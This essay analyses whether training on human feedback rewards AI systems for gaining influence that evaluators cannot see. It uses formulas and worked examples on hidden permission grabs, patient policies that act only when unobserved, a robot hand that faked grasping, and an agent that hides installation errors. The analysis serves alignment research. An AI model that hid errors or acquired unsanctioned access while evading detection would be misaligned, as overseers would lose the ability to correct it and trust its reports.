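# Whether human-feedback training selects for influence that overseers cannot see

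## How training on human feedback works and where its evaluators cannot see

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI systems in which people judge samples of a system's behaviour and a learning algorithm makes the kinds of behaviour they liked more common. OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, and companies still use it as one part of training chatbots and the software agents that carry out tasks on a computer. Some AI safety researchers suspect that RLHF may also favour systems that gain influence in ways people don't see, because people can only mark down the attempts to gain power that they notice.

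Suppose a company is training an AI assistant to handle office requests, and people score its work. In one trial, the assistant refuses to finish a report until somebody gives it the administrator's password. The scorer marks it down, and after enough such marks the assistant stops making these demands. In another trial, the assistant needs one folder but requests the whole shared drive. The computer system grants the request automatically, and the report turns out well. The scorer reads the report and gives it full marks. The assistant keeps the access and is never marked down for it. If the extra files made the report better, the good mark even rewarded the assistant for getting them, and none of this requires the assistant to want anything.

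Training changes the *policy*, the rule that turns what the model observes into what it does. This rule is held in the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. The *evaluator* is the person or model that scores behaviour during training. The *overseer* is the developer or institution that relies on those scores to decide what to train and release. The evaluator and overseer often know different things. In the office example, the overseer could have looked up the permission in the system's records, while the evaluator had only the report.

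### From ratings to a trained policy

The classic recipe for training on human feedback has three stages, and Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) is still organised around them. The standard example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its text predictor GPT-3. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who began by writing good answers to prompts (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, which produced a starting policy.

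Next, the researchers sampled between four and nine replies to each prompt, and a contractor ranked them. A ranking of nine replies yields 36 pairwise comparisons. These comparisons are noisy, with two contractors agreeing about 73% of the time.

People cannot rank everything a policy writes in training, so the researchers trained a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which reply a contractor would prefer. It takes a prompt and a reply and returns one number. Write x for the prompt, y_w for the reply the contractor preferred and y_l for the one the contractor rejected. The reward model r_θ, with weights θ, gives a reply the score r_θ(x, y). The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns the gap between two scores into a probability of preference:

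$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of one point gives 73%, and a gap of two gives 88%. Training adjusts θ to make the contractors' actual choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss:

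$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

D is the collection of comparisons, and 𝔼 means the average over it. The loss is small when the reward model scores the preferred reply well above the other, and it grows when the model scores the preferred reply lower.

Each comparison in the preference dataset D records which reply the evaluator preferred, but not why. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) list this as a core limitation of RLHF. They add that the model being trained generates the replies. If the replies people prefer also share some other trait, the reward model may learn to reward that trait as well as quality.

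In the last stage no person scores anything. The policy writes replies to another set of prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT), the reward model scores each one, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. The quantity it tries to maximise is expected reward minus a charge for drifting away from the starting model:

$$J(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D',\; y\sim \pi_\phi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\phi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

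Here π_φ is the policy with weights φ, D′ is the set of prompts, and π_ref is the starting model, frozen before this stage. The first term is the average score of the policy's replies. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL measures how far the policy has moved from π_ref. It is the average, over replies the policy now writes, of the logarithm of how much more likely each reply is under the policy than under π_ref, and it is zero when the two models behave identically. The number β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this movement. Developers include the penalty because a reward model is reliable only for replies like those it learned from. As Lambert describes, if training pushes too hard on the reward model's score, real quality rises for a while and then falls as the score keeps climbing.

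Lambert also derives the policy π\* that would maximise this objective exactly. From that solution one can read off the odds between any two replies y₁ and y₂ to the same prompt:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)} \; e^{\,(r_\theta(x,y_1)-r_\theta(x,y_2))/\beta}$$

With β at 0.5, a one-point lead in score multiplies the starting odds of a reply over its rival by about 7.4. If the two replies score the same, their odds do not change. So a habit of collecting spare permissions would neither grow nor shrink if it did not affect the scores, and it would grow if it raised them by making the reports slightly better. Real training only approximates this. All of a model's behaviour also depends on the same weights, so rewarding one habit can strengthen another.

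The training procedure worked by its own measure, since the contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's replies to the original GPT-3's about 85% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues caution that the procedure fitted the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF in commercial systems as a continuing process of revising the comparisons, safety policies and reward models. Other AI models now do much of the judging. Lambert estimates that one human comparison costs a dollar or more, while a judgment from a leading model costs less than a cent. Model graders often use a rubric, a list of criteria for one particular prompt. When a task has a checkable answer, developers can instead use a program to test whether the sum is right or the code runs. An agent that takes many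 steps with software tools may get a single reward at the end of the run.

These graders have blind spots too. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human judgments are noisy but unbiased, while AI judgments are consistent but biased. A policy can learn to satisfy a consistent bias. Some model graders, for instance, prefer their own answers to those of other models. A rubric scores only the qualities it lists. One that Lambert reproduces, for a request about a museum exhibition, asks for exactly five artifacts, a different culture for each, and clear writing. A test of the final answer doesn't score how the agent reached it or anything the agent picked up along the way.

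### Four sources of blind spots

Each of these scores is an indirect measure. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) treats human approval as a proxy because behaviour that people would rate highly tends to be behaviour they want, so long as they can monitor and understand it. The link weakens when a system is too sophisticated to follow or can deceive its rater, and human feedback also has to cover behaviour whose consequences nobody has seen yet. Carlsmith gives an example of the same problem from before AI, in which railway builders who were paid by the mile laid track that nobody needed.

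A blind spot is anything that matters to the outcome but that the evaluator does not observe or does not understand. Blind spots can arise in four ways, and the remedies differ.

The evaluator may never see the act. The office assistant's permission is one example, and another is the simulated robot hand that only seemed to grasp a ball from the camera's angle. The problem was less obvious in InstructGPT. Its contractors mostly compared replies from policies that had not yet undergone reinforcement learning, so a habit that first appeared in that last stage could spread before anyone had ranked an example of it. Better records and fresh comparisons help with this problem.

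Records help less when an evaluator sees an act but doesn't understand it. In their position paper *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, which argues from other people's findings, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) expect evaluation to get harder as models produce long documents, code with possible security holes, and conclusions drawn from a vast literature. For example, a contractor who reads the full log of an agent's commands may mistake the one line that creates a second user account for a routine step. To catch it, the contractor needs expertise, time, or help from a tool that can itself make mistakes.

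Timing is a separate problem because even an expert with a complete log may have to judge a reply before its effects appear. Ouyang and colleagues first asked contractors to flag replies that were "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it took "too much speculation about how the outputs would ultimately be used". They instead asked about things a contractor could check in the text, such as sexual or violent content. Their training setup had the same limit because each episode ended as soon as the reward model had scored the reply, so no later event could affect the reward. This matters for influence because the benefits of access and trust usually come later.

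Finally, the evaluator may hold a false belief that the model can exploit. A scorer might know about the shared-drive permission but wrongly think it expires when the task ends. The model may have planted the belief, or the evaluator may have already held it. Ngo and colleagues give an example of the latter: a policy matches its answers to the supervisor's stated views, whether or not they are true. Researchers have found this behavior in language models trained with RLHF. A policy can learn it without modeling the supervisor's mind, because trial and error finds any mistake that reliably earns reward. More information may not help, since a confident evaluator will interpret it to fit the false belief.

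The four often occur together. For example, an agent's false summary can persuade an evaluator to skip a log that the evaluator would have struggled to read anyway.

### What counts as influence

*Influence* here means the ability to affect what happens, through resources, access, people's trust or a say in one's own future training. It is close to Carlsmith's notion of power, which is roughly whatever helps many different agents pursue many different aims. Carlsmith's examples include money, computing power, social influence and people's growing reliance on a system. Carlsmith is mainly concerned with systems that plan and understand what power would do for them, but a policy can have influence as defined here without planning. The office assistant has gained influence if it can now read the whole drive, whatever internal process led to that.

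Plenty of influence is harmless, and some is intended, since an assistant that manages a calendar needs access to it. The worry is about influence that overseers did not mean to grant and do not know about.

Influence is also different from plain bad behaviour. Carlsmith imagines a system that runs an electrical grid for two towns and, in certain storms, sends power to only one. That could do serious harm, but the system has not tried to gain more control or to stop engineers from taking away the control it has.

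Deception is also different from gaining influence. A model that falsely reports a passing test has deceived its evaluator but may have gained nothing beyond a good mark, while the office assistant told no lies. Flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, means telling users what they want to hear. It brings no influence if the user just closes the window, but it may bring a lot if the user starts to hand over decisions or if the user's ratings feed the next round of training. An experiment that catches a model lying or flattering therefore hasn't yet shown that the model gained influence. Showing that requires checking what the model could do afterwards that it could not do before.

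The question matters because overseers treat the results of training as evidence. Suppose an assistant's open demands for passwords fall from fifty a week to none. The policy may have stopped seeking access, or it may now gain access by routes the evaluators do not check. The weekly count would be the same in either case. Ngo and colleagues make this point about misbehaviour in general, and cite a case that involved no intent to deceive. Digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and mutate, evolved to recognise when an experimenter was evaluating them. They stopped the unwanted behaviour during the evaluation and resumed it afterwards. Evolution in a computer is very different from RLHF, but the case shows that selection alone can produce concealment.

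The stakes depend on how capable the systems become. Carlsmith argues that most faulty technology does limited damage and doesn't resist repair, whereas a system that seeks power may try to keep its overseers from correcting it. In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5%, calling the figure subjective and highly unstable, and a year later raised it to more than 10%. In the same report, Carlsmith also considers a better outcome. Training will presumably select hard against the power-seeking that people can observe, and this might teach a system not to consider such plans at all, even when unobserved. Carlsmith would count that as great news, but thinks it looks like "a delicate dance", because the system would have to keep passing over plans that it was well placed to recognize as useful.

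## The argument step by step and the conditions it needs

The argument that human feedback favours hidden influence has five premises:

1. Influence is useful to the policy. It helps with the task that evaluators score, or it serves some aim that the policy has for later.
2. Evaluators mark down the attempts to gain influence that they notice.
3. Some ways of gaining influence escape their notice.
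4. The policy can find those ways, and can tell them from the ones evaluators notice.
5. Training reinforces whatever scores well.

If all five are true, open attempts at influence should disappear while hidden ones persist or spread. The office assistant fits this pattern, since training removed its demands for a password but not its requests for broad folder access.

The two kinds of usefulness in the first premise have very different support. Researchers have watched agents learn to take control of things because it helped them score. Carlsmith describes an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of simulated agents played hide-and-seek in a space with movable blocks and ramps. Hiders were rewarded for staying out of sight and seekers for spotting them, and neither team was rewarded for touching the objects. The hiders still learned to barricade themselves in with blocks. The seekers then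 learned to use a ramp to get over the barricade, and the hiders learned to lock the ramp away first. The agents did not conceal this behavior, and OpenAI was not trying to discourage it, so the experiment supports the first premise but does not test the next three.

Usefulness for later aims is more speculative, because it requires the policy to have aims that outlast the task. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) imagines such policies, which score well because doing so helps them gain influence.

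The third premise requires evaluators to miss some kinds of attempt much more often than others. An evaluator who misses half the attempts of every kind halves the punishment for each, which leaves the policy no less-punished kind to switch to. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), a framework for auditing raters' errors, draws a similar distinction between independent errors, which shrink when developers pool many judgments, and systematic shifts, which can persist through the reward model into the policy.

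For most of the argument, "tell them apart" in the fourth premise only means that the policy's behaviour comes to differ between the two kinds of attempt. Differing marks can cause this even if the policy doesn't understand its evaluators. Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, calls the result the *nearest unblocked strategy*. It describes a case where a designer penalises one bad behaviour, but the system's next-best option is a very similar one that the penalty doesn't cover. For the assistant, the penalised behaviour is demanding a password, and the similar one is requesting a folder with overly broad permissions.

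### Three conclusions that are easy to confuse

From these premises one can draw three conclusions, and evidence for one of them may say little about the others.

*Direct selection* means that hidden influence becomes more common because it raises the score. It requires that influence help with the scored task, that evaluators miss some kind of attempt, and that the policy happen to make such attempts often enough for training to reinforce them. The policy doesn't need later aims or knowledge that it is in training. Direct selection can also happen without punishment, but open attempts would then spread alongside hidden ones. Punishment removes the open ones.

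*Neutral survival* means that a tendency to seek influence persists because it neither raises nor lowers the score. The influence need not help with the task, but evaluators must miss almost all of it, because even rare detection would lower the average score and training would select against the tendency. Since the scoring doesn't reward the tendency, it must come from somewhere else, such as the human writing that the model learned to imitate before RLHF. Neutral survival also predicts no growth, so a steady rise in hidden influence during training would need a different explanation.

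*Selection for patience* means that punishing caught attempts teaches a policy to act only when it expects not to be caught or corrected. Cotra (2022) gives the best-known version of this claim in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. The argument requires punishment. It also requires a stronger ability to tell attempts apart, because the policy must predict before acting whether anyone will notice. That prediction takes situational awareness, which means the model knows that it is a model in training or testing and knows how it is scored. If training never offers a safe opportunity, the policy also needs a reason to take one that comes later.

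The last requirement, a long time horizon, matters because a system that cares only about the next ten minutes gains little from waiting. Carlsmith therefore regards short time horizons as a promising safeguard. But he expects demand for systems with longer horizons, such as those that run factories or companies, and he expects that training on tasks with many sequential steps will tend to lengthen a system's horizon anyway.

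Even a system with long-term aims may prefer an alternative to taking power. In a later essay, *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), Carlsmith writes that the earlier report left this part of the argument "too amorphous". Even if power would be useful to the system, whether it seeks power depends on how its best plan for taking power compares with its best alternative. That comparison includes the chance of success, the consequences of failure, what the system would have to do along the way, and how satisfied it would be without taking power. Carlsmith's example is an employee who considers hacking the company's payment system. Someone with a good salary and a dislike of stealing might leave the money alone even with nobody watching. Similarly, a policy may be able to wait for a safe moment to take power and still have no reason to do so.

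### A worked example

Suppose that gaining influence adds g points to the score by making the work better. Evaluators catch the attempt with probability d, and when they catch it they subtract a penalty of P points. Averaged over many attempts, the extra reward is

$$r = g - dP$$

Let g = 3 and P = 10. Evaluators catch an open grab, such as the demand for a password, 90% of the time, so it earns an average of 3 − 9 = −6. They catch a hidden grab, such as the broad folder request, only 10% of the time, so it earns an average of 3 − 1 = +2. Honest work that gains no influence earns nothing extra. The numbers are illustrative.

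Before training, the policy works honestly in 98% of cases, grabs openly in 1% and grabs covertly in 1%. The exact solution to the RLHF objective multiplies each of these shares by exp(r/β) and then rescales them so that they add up to 100%. With β, the strength of the drift penalty, set to 1:

| Behaviour | Chance of detection | Extra reward | Share before | Multiplier | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
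| Honest work | – | 0 | 98% | 1 | 93.0% |
| Open grab | 0.9 | −6 | 1% | 0.0025 | 0.002% |
| Hidden grab | 0.1 | +2 | 1% | 7.4 | 7.0% |

Open grabs nearly vanish, and hidden ones become seven times as common. In a thousand tasks, the policy used to make 20 grabs, of which evaluators caught 10 (nine open and one hidden). It now makes 70, of which they catch seven. A developer who counted only the caught grabs would therefore report a 30% drop, even though the total had more than tripled.

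A weaker drift penalty makes things worse. At β = 0.5 the hidden share reaches 36%, and at β = 0.25 it reaches 97%.

A harsher penalty could remedy this. A grab produces a net loss when dP exceeds g, so P must exceed g/d. That threshold is 3.3 for the open grab and 30 for the hidden grab, which is three times the penalty in the example. At P = 40, the hidden grab's net gain is −1, and its share falls to about 0.4%.

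However, harsher penalties also raise the reward for hiding better. Suppose the policy finds a variant that evaluators catch 5% of the time instead of 10%. At P = 10, the variant is worth half a point more than the ordinary hidden grab. At P = 40, it is worth two points more, earning +1 where the ordinary one earns −1. If evaluators never catch the variant, no penalty is large enough to make it unprofitable. Better detection doesn't have this drawback in this model. At P = 10, catching just over 30% of hidden grabs would make them unprofitable.

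Suppose influence does nothing for the score, so that g = 0. Evaluators still catch a tenth of the hidden grabs, so each one earns −1 on average, and their share falls from 1% to about 0.4%. Even patchy oversight reduces a behavior that has no benefit to offset the risk of being caught. If evaluators never catch hidden grabs (g = 0 and d = 0), the share stays at 1%. This neutral survival requires evaluators to miss every hidden grab.

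The argument needs one more step to cover patience, because the formula strictly applies only to replies to the same prompt, and here the competition is between dispositions. As a rough illustration, suppose the starting mixture is 98% honest, 1% reckless (it grabs influence whenever it can) and 1% patient (it grabs influence only when it expects a chance of detection below g/P, or 0.3). If evaluators watch every training task closely (d = 0.9), the reckless disposition loses six points a task and disappears. The patient one never expects a low enough chance of detection to act, so it behaves exactly like the honest one, earns the same and keeps its 1% share. If monitoring lapses to d = 0.1 in one task out of ten, the patient disposition gains an average of 0.2 points a task and its share rises to 1.2%.

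In this picture, punishment strongly favors patient policies over reckless ones but gives them little or no advantage over honest ones. Whether a real policy ends up patient or honest would then depend mostly on factors outside the scoring, such as what the model was like before this training and which disposition is easier for a network to learn.

### Why evaluators need not perceive a trait for it to spread

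A general rule lies behind these numbers. Write η for 1/β, so that a larger η means stronger optimisation, and let t be any trait of the policy's behaviour, measured as a number. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that under this weighting the average of t changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the reward:

$$\frac{d}{d\eta}\,\mathbb{E}_\eta[t] = \mathrm{Cov}_\eta(t, r)$$

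The covariance is positive when behaviour with more of the trait tends to score above average, and negative when it tends to score below. It arises because raising η by a small amount δ multiplies the share of each behaviour by roughly 1 + δ(r − r̄), where r̄ is the policy's current average reward. Behaviour therefore gains share if it scores above average and loses share if it scores below. Adding up the effect on t over all behaviours gives 𝔼[t(r − r̄)], which is the covariance. Biologists describe natural selection with a similar covariance between a trait and reproductive success.

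For a trait that a behaviour either has or lacks, the covariance breaks into two factors:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(t,r) = p(1-p)\,\big(\bar r_{\text{with}} - \bar r_{\text{without}}\big)$$

Here p is the share of behaviour that has the trait, and the bracketed term is the difference in average reward between behaviour with the trait and behaviour without it. In the worked example, the hidden grab starts at p = 0.01 with a reward gap of about 2, so its share initially rises by about two percentage points per unit of η. By η = 1, the share is 7% and is rising by 13 percentage points per unit. If a trait's share starts at zero, it stays at zero regardless of how much reward the trait would have received.

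The evaluator's judgment enters both formulas only through r, and neither formula includes what the evaluator perceives. The assistant's spare permissions can therefore spread because they improve its reports, even if no evaluator has ever thought about permissions. A trait can also spread without causing the good marks. If the replies in which the assistant asks for extra access happen to have the tidiest formatting, rewarding tidy formatting would spread the requests too, at least until training produced tidy replies without them.

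Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction on sycophancy, using factual questions in which the user pushes a wrong answer. For each prompt they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. They then had a model write N replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. This is a simple way to optimise against a reward model without training anything. As N grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where agreeing replies had scored higher and less common on the others, as the rule predicts.

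This is good evidence that the direction of change follows the reward gap. It isn't evidence about influence, and an attentive rater can notice sycophancy but not a permission that appears only in the system's records. The proof also assumes a reward model with unlimited data and an optimiser that reaches the exact solution. Under strong optimisation, rare replies with extremely high scores can outweigh the average and reverse the direction that the reward gap initially suggests. The size of such effects in real training is a separate question. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* uses a similar formula for its own kind of bias and concludes that nobody has yet measured the size of the effect in RLHF systems.

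### Whether punishing open attempts also removes hidden ones

The worked example treats open and hidden attempts to gain power as separate behaviors with separate rewards. Since both depend on the same weights, punishing one may also reduce the other. Carlsmith raises the hope that training against observed power-seeking might also remove power-seeking thought, and that hope depends on this kind of spillover.

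Carlsmith's reply starts from a system that has a broad and accurate picture of the world, including what money, access or computing power would let it do. The system uses that picture to plan for goals that differ in some way from what its designers wanted, and power would help it achieve them. To stay harmless, it would have to overlook the usefulness of power in every situation it meets, while remaining resourceful about everything else.

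People might seem to do something like this, but if Carlsmith is right, their example is weak evidence about a planner whose aims power would regularly serve. Carlsmith reports a suggestion from the researcher Ben Garfinkel that most people hardly ever consider plans that involve murder, perhaps because their upbringing has successfully reinforced a rule against it. Carlsmith answers that murder really doesn't serve most people's aims, because they value other people's lives and would face all sorts of consequences, so they lose nothing by ignoring it. Carlsmith would expect people to consider murder much more often in a violent and lawless place where it regularly served their aims.

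Another objection is that humans seek power because evolution often rewarded it directly, and AI systems won't share that history. Carlsmith takes one version of this seriously, which is that developers can try to create systems that don't seek power, while human evolution involved no such effort. Carlsmith also concedes that the case for expecting power-seeking in new situations is weaker if training has rewarded a system for getting results without observable power-seeking. Carlsmith leaves open how far the effects of such training extend beyond what people observe, a question that "looms large".

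The reply about planners is strongest against the hope that training will prevent patience. It applies less to a policy like the office assistant's, which may have picked up a habit without planning anything. The outcome then depends on how broadly the network generalises from the punishments it receives. In the worked example, suppose that some fraction c of the pressure against open grabs carries over to hidden ones. The hidden grab's effective reward becomes 2 − 6c, which is negative once c exceeds a third. That seems a modest requirement, but the pressure ends once open grabs have disappeared, because training depends on what the policy actually does and evaluators have nothing left to punish. Any hidden grabs that remain still receive good marks.

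Timing may therefore matter a lot. The 2025 essay *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes training as a process in which patterns of computation gain or lose control over a model's actions according to the behaviour they cause. In one of its examples, a model early in training tries a trick to inflate its score, gets caught a few times, and never tries anything similar again, even though a subtler version would have scored higher. In the covariance rule, p falls to nearly zero before the model can try the hidden version. The essay adds that many current models probably finish training without trying some of the tricks that would have raised their scores. This is an obstacle to direct selection, but it weakens as developers train for longer and models explore more.

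Developers also select among models after scoring, when they test a model and decide whether to release it or train it further. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that this stage works against many unwanted motives. For example, a model that wants only reward would fail a test that openly offers high reward for doing something harmful. But a model that wants to be released, because it wants influence afterwards, has a reason to refuse the offer. If developers can't reliably identify such models, their tests may favour the ones that are best at passing.

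More than one kind of policy can thus produce a clean record in training. The essay's 2026 follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that different motives can produce nearly identical behaviour in training but radically different behaviour after release. It also acknowledges that the original model has a large omission, since it ignores how an AI's motives might change as the AI reflects on them.

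### The conditions

A case that confirmed every part of the argument would meet eight conditions. A case that meets only some of them is still informative, because none of the three conclusions depends on all eight.

1. The system gains influence. It can afterwards affect something that it could not affect before, beyond earning a good mark.
2. Evaluators notice some attempts to gain influence and mark them down. Direct selection can happen without this, but selection for patience cannot.
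3. Evaluators do not observe, or do not understand, some other way of gaining influence at the time they assign the score.
4. The policy gains influence in that unnoticed way during training, even if only rarely. A patient policy may hold off until training is over.
5. Doing so raises the score by more than the expected penalty, as direct selection requires. For neutral survival it only has to cost nothing.
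6. The behaviour becomes more common because of the training. A comparison with the policy before training, or with one that learned from different feedback, can show this. Neutral survival predicts no increase.
7. The policy acts differently depending on whether evaluators would notice. For patience, it must be able to predict this before it acts.
8. The policy has aims that outlast the scored task, and seeking influence serves them better than its alternatives do. Direct selection and neutral survival do not depend on this.

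## A simulated robot hand that only seemed to grasp, and the mathematics of partial observation

In the first case, from 2017, a simulated robot hand trained on human judgments learned to look as though it was grasping an object. The hand gained no influence by doing this, but the case is simple enough to follow every step from the judges' blind spot to the rewarded behaviour. Researchers have since worked out the mathematics for the class of problems it belongs to.

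### The hand and the camera

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots without showing them the score. An agent began by acting at random. A person watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of its behaviour and, for each pair, chose the better clip or answered "tie" or "can't tell". These choices trained a reward model, much as in InstructGPT, but raters kept comparing clips of the agent's new behaviour throughout training.

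The method needed little human time. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, and 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match training on the true reward in eight robotics tasks. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

The researchers told contractors to "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip". That makes sense if the aim is consistent answers, but it also means that whatever the clip leaves out cannot affect the reward. The researchers recognised this in the case of torque (twisting force at the joints). The standard robotics tasks subtract points for large torques, and the team removed these penalties because a person can't see torque in a video.

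The account of the grasping hand comes from OpenAI's blog post *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which accompanied the paper. The paper itself does not mention it. The robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The survey *AI Deception* (2023) adds that the hand never touched the object, a ball, and that the raters' approval reinforced this behavior. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the raters judge depth.

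The training method suggests how the behavior developed, though OpenAI did not publish a step-by-step history. Early on, the hand moves mostly at random, and in a few clips it hovers in front of the ball. The raters prefer those clips. The reward model then gives higher scores to similar positions, and the policy moves the hand there more often. The policy never needs to represent the camera or the rater, or to plan to fool anyone. *AI Deception* likewise attributes the result to the structure of the training environment and says that the AI was not explicitly aware of its evaluator. Under the covariance rule, hovering spread because it was associated with above-average reward.

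Asking for more comparisons would not have helped, because new clips of the hand filmed from the same angle would have shown the same apparent grasp. Christiano and colleagues found that fresh comparisons matter in other cases. When they trained the reward model only on clips from the beginning of training, some agents in the game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and the volleys went on forever. A rater who sees such a volley in a new clip can mark it down.

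The blog post describes the hand in only a few sentences and an animation, and gives no figures for how often the trick appeared. It is therefore good evidence that human feedback can reward a false appearance, but of little use for estimating how common this is.

### True return and observed return

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) built a general theory of this problem in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. Earlier mathematical work on RLHF had assumed that the evaluator sees everything. Under that assumption, enough comparisons reveal how much the evaluator values every possible episode, up to a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best. Lang and colleagues asked what happens if the evaluator sees only part of each episode.

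Let s stand for everything that happens in one episode, and let G(s) be its *return*, the total value that the evaluator would assign to it with full knowledge. The true return of a policy π is the average over the episodes it produces:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi}\big[G(s)\big]$$

The evaluator does not see s. An *observation function* O turns the episode into what the evaluator does see, O(s), such as a video from one angle or a log file. Several different episodes can produce the same observation. The evaluator therefore has a *belief* B(s′ | O(s)), which is the probability that the evaluator assigns to each possible episode s′ after seeing O(s). The evaluator judges the episode by its expected value under that belief:

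$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B\big(s' \mid O(s)\big)\, G(s'), \qquad J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi}\big[G_{\text{obs}}(s)\big]$$

J_obs is the *observed return*, or how good the policy looks on average. The evaluator's comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry formula with G_obs in place of G. Standard reward-model training assumes that the evaluator judged the whole episode, so with unlimited data the model learns G_obs. Lang and colleagues prove that, if each episode always produces the same observation, the optimal policy under RLHF's learned reward is the one with the highest J_obs.

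Suppose, using invented numbers, that a real grasp is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0. From the camera's angle, a grasping hand and a hovering hand look the same, and a rater who sees either is 90% sure that it is a grasp. One policy tries to grasp the ball, succeeds 60% of the time and visibly fails otherwise. Its true return is 0.6 and its observed return is 0.54. Another policy always hovers. Its true return is 0 and its observed return is 0.9, so training favours it. OpenAI's white lines changed the observation function so that hovering and grasping looked different, and raters then had no reason to give hovering a high value.

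The gap between J and J_obs also depends on what the evaluator believes about the policy. Lang and colleagues show that it disappears if the evaluator knows exactly how the policy behaves and reasons perfectly from that knowledge, a case they call unrealistic. A rater who knew that this hand always hovers would give its clips no credit, however convincing they looked. In practice, training keeps changing the policy, and raters may keep interpreting its behaviour as they did before.

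The office assistant's spare permissions can be described the same way. If the overseer would penalize unneeded access, G includes that penalty, but G_obs omits it if the scorer reads only the report and assumes that the assistant took only the access it needed.

### A failed installation that leaves no trace

In one example, Lang and colleagues analyse an agent that sets up software on a user's computer. It first installs a graphics driver, which earns 1 point. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics chips. Success earns another 10 points and failure loses 5. The agent can also attempt the installation with error messages switched off, so that a failure leaves no trace in the log, which is all the evaluator reads. The user dislikes hidden failures slightly more than open ones, so a hidden failure loses 6 points.

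Suppose the installation works half the time. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the evaluator thinks it equally likely that the agent never tried to install it and that the agent hid a failure. Never trying is worth 1 in total and hiding a failure is worth 1 − 6 = −5, so the evaluator values the log at the average, −2. A failure shown in the log is worth 1 − 5 = −4, and the evaluator can see that. The evaluator therefore rates a hidden failure above a visible one, although the hidden failure is actually worth less.

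| After installing the driver, the agent | True return J | Observed return J_obs | Evaluation error J_obs − J |
|---|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 | −3 |
| tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| tries CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 | +1.5 |

The best policy attempts the task and logs any error, but RLHF selects the policy that hides errors. Under that policy, half of all episodes succeed and are worth 11, and half end in a silent log that appears to be worth −2, so the average apparent value is 4.5.

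The evaluator in this example already suspects a hidden failure half the time, but they would have to be much more suspicious to rate a silent log below an open failure. If they think a hidden failure has probability h, they value the silent log at 1 − 6h, which falls below the −4 of an open failure only when h exceeds 5/6, or about 83%. The threshold is this high because the innocent explanation, that the agent never tried, is much better than an open failure.

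Lang and colleagues checked this threshold by training reward models on comparisons from a simulated evaluator. They varied the evaluator's suspicion and the penalty for hiding, and the learned policy switched from hiding errors to logging them exactly where the formula predicted.

More suspicion can cause a different problem. Suppose the installation works only 10% of the time and the evaluator is 90% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure. The best policy is to stop after installing the driver, which has a true return of 1. But stopping also leaves a silent log, so its observed return is −4.4. Attempting the installation and logging any error has a true and observed return of −2.5, while hiding the error has an observed return of about −2.9. RLHF therefore selects a policy that attempts an installation that will probably fail, because a logged error shows the evaluator that the failure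 wasn't hidden.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues name these two failures after first splitting the evaluator's mistakes into two kinds. The *overestimation error* of an episode is the amount by which it looks better than it is, and the *underestimation error* is the amount by which it looks worse. Their averages over a policy's episodes are E⁺(π) and E⁻(π), which are never negative.

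A policy shows *deceptive inflation*, compared with some reference policy, if it has a higher overestimation error and a higher observed return. Hiding the error in the first version of the example qualifies, since it raises E⁺ from 0 to 1.5. A policy shows *overjustification* if it has a lower underestimation error but also a lower true return, as when the agent attempts a hopeless installation to clear itself of suspicion. "Deceptive" here follows the definition in *AI Deception*, under which a system deceives if it systematically causes false beliefs while pursuing something other than the truth, so the term doesn't imply intent.

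The central theorem covers any setting in which a given episode always produces the same observation. Let π\* be a policy that is truly best but does not have the highest observed return, and let π_obs be a policy that has the highest observed return but is not truly best. Then π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with π\*.

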